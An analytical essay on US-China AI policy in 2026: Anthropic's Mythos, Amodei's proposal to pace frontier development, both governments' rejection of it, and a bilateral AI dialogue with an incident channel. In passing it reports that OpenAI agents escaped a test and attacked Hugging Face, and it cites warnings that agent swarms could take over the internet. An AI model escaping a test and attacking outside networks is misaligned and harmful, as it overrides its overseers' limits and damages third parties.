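In March, a month before Anthropic announced Mythos, Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told officials and investors in Beijing that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. According to Chow, she said her field already had a practical path to it. Chinese work on self-improving systems therefore began before Anthropic's claims in June, and the five-year plan of March 2026 already included general AI.

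According to Singer and Sheehan's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), Chinese AI policy has shifted back and forth between promoting growth and keeping control since 2017, depending partly on how capable China's leaders thought the country was compared with others, and partly on the economy. If they are right, proof of an American lead should push Beijing towards growth and lighter rules. But it would be hard to distinguish this effect of Mythos from the effect of a weak economy.

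A shortage of computing power also limited how China could respond. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was building its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought China was probably many years behind. He had an interest in saying so because he was defending the American restrictions, but DeepSeek's founder had also complained of the shortage.

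Mythos probably gave Chinese companies and officials one more reason to continue what they were already doing. Seven months is too short to see an effect on chip factories or national budgets, which take years to change.

### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and then cooperating internationally, including with China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported his call.

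Amodei also wanted the United States to stay ahead. He asked it to keep restricting sales of the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. A few days earlier, the FBI and two other agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless, said many AI companies used the technique, and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly.

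Amodei links the controls to the slowdown. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his claim that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them. A larger lead would therefore leave more time for safety.

If the American lead is L months of Chinese progress, and American companies slow to a fraction s of the Chinese pace, the lead lasts L / (1 − s) months. The middle column of the table uses Epoch AI's average of seven months for L.

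| American pace compared with China's | A 3-month lead lasts | A 7-month lead lasts | A 12-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 12 months | 28 months | 48 months |
| Half | 6 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| Complete stop | 3 months | 7 months | 12 months |

A moderate slowdown could therefore last for years before China caught up. This assumes that American decisions don't affect the Chinese pace. If Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models and publications, slower American progress would slow them too, and the lead would last longer. Curbing distillation would widen the lead but weaken this effect.

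Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, doubts that Americans would ever feel far enough ahead to slow down. When she visited Washington, several people told her that a larger lead would make them comfortable with pacing, but none could say how large. Evaluations had consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones over the previous year, yet Americans kept describing China as catching up or about to win. She attributes this to anxiety, which leads people to mistake China's ambitions for achievements, its resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole picture. If she is right, people can always argue against slowing down by saying that the US needs a larger lead first.

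Someone who expects AI to start improving itself soon could reply that no lead is too large, because even a small one might become permanent. That argument would be just as persuasive to a Chinese planner, who would have the same reason never to slow down.

### Rejected by both governments

Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, answered Amodei two days after the essay appeared. He said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. The state-run Global Times had already called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions to contain China.

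China Daily, another state newspaper, said the American companies wanted to blunt China's advance, win friendly policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the newspaper's complaint that a global safety framework "that excludes China is not quite global". The complaint was partly unfair, since Amodei had written that global pacing would require cooperation with China, but he had offered China little in return. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, told NPR that the obvious question for Beijing was what cooperation would look like if Washington wanted its help with safety while restricting its access to computing power.

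Amodei's proposal was poor reassurance because, like Churchill's naval holiday, it would have kept the proposer's side ahead. His essay could have come from a company that sincerely feared losing control of AI or from one that mainly wanted to hold China back, so Chinese readers could learn little from it about Anthropic's motives. Anthropic gave up more by accepting outside evaluators, but that was evidence about its attitude to safety, not about American intentions towards China. Amodei also couldn't promise anything on behalf of the US government.

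President Trump also rejected the proposal. On 14 September he called the efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Beijing objected for the opposite reason, that the proposal would keep China behind.

Neither government dismissed the risks altogether. Chinese standards officials, working with the internet regulator, had already said that AI needed monitoring because it might escape human control. In its attack on Amodei, China Daily wrote that the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone, and pointed to their planned talks.

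### The dialogue

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi came to Washington in late September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. The governments then announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

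American and Chinese officials had met to discuss AI before Mythos, in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Mythos and the Hugging Face attack may have made new talks more urgent, and Stan's report of anxiety in Beijing suggests that they did for the Chinese side. But Trump and Xi were also trying to steady relations more broadly, including on trade, so the dialogue might have happened without either event.

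Bessent, who leads the American side, said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in command of them.

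The incident channel is the most practical result so far. If agents from an American company escaped a test and attacked a Chinese network, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack by the US government. A quick message through the channel could prevent a dangerous response. But an attacker could also use the channel to lie, so its value depends on whether each government can check what the other tells it.

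Six days after Bessent's speech, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control at all times, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said afterwards that both leaders favoured safeguards, "at least on a minimal basis". Asked what that meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, as the Czech news site iDNES.cz reported in *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

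Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. Even a written agreement would be hard to verify, since an outsider can't see whether an officer made a decision or merely approved what a machine recommended. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the Chinese army wants to use AI to decide faster than its opponents, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine unless governments set clear limits.

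Bessent also said that the agreement would not affect the competition. He argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. Two months earlier, Chen had described American models as a threat to China. Each government was now publicly treating the other's AI as a danger to its networks. The most serious AI attack of the summer, however, had come from an American company's own test.

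At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI, but added that "we have to be careful". China and the United States had scheduled another round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網). Their teams were still deciding on the agenda and attendees.
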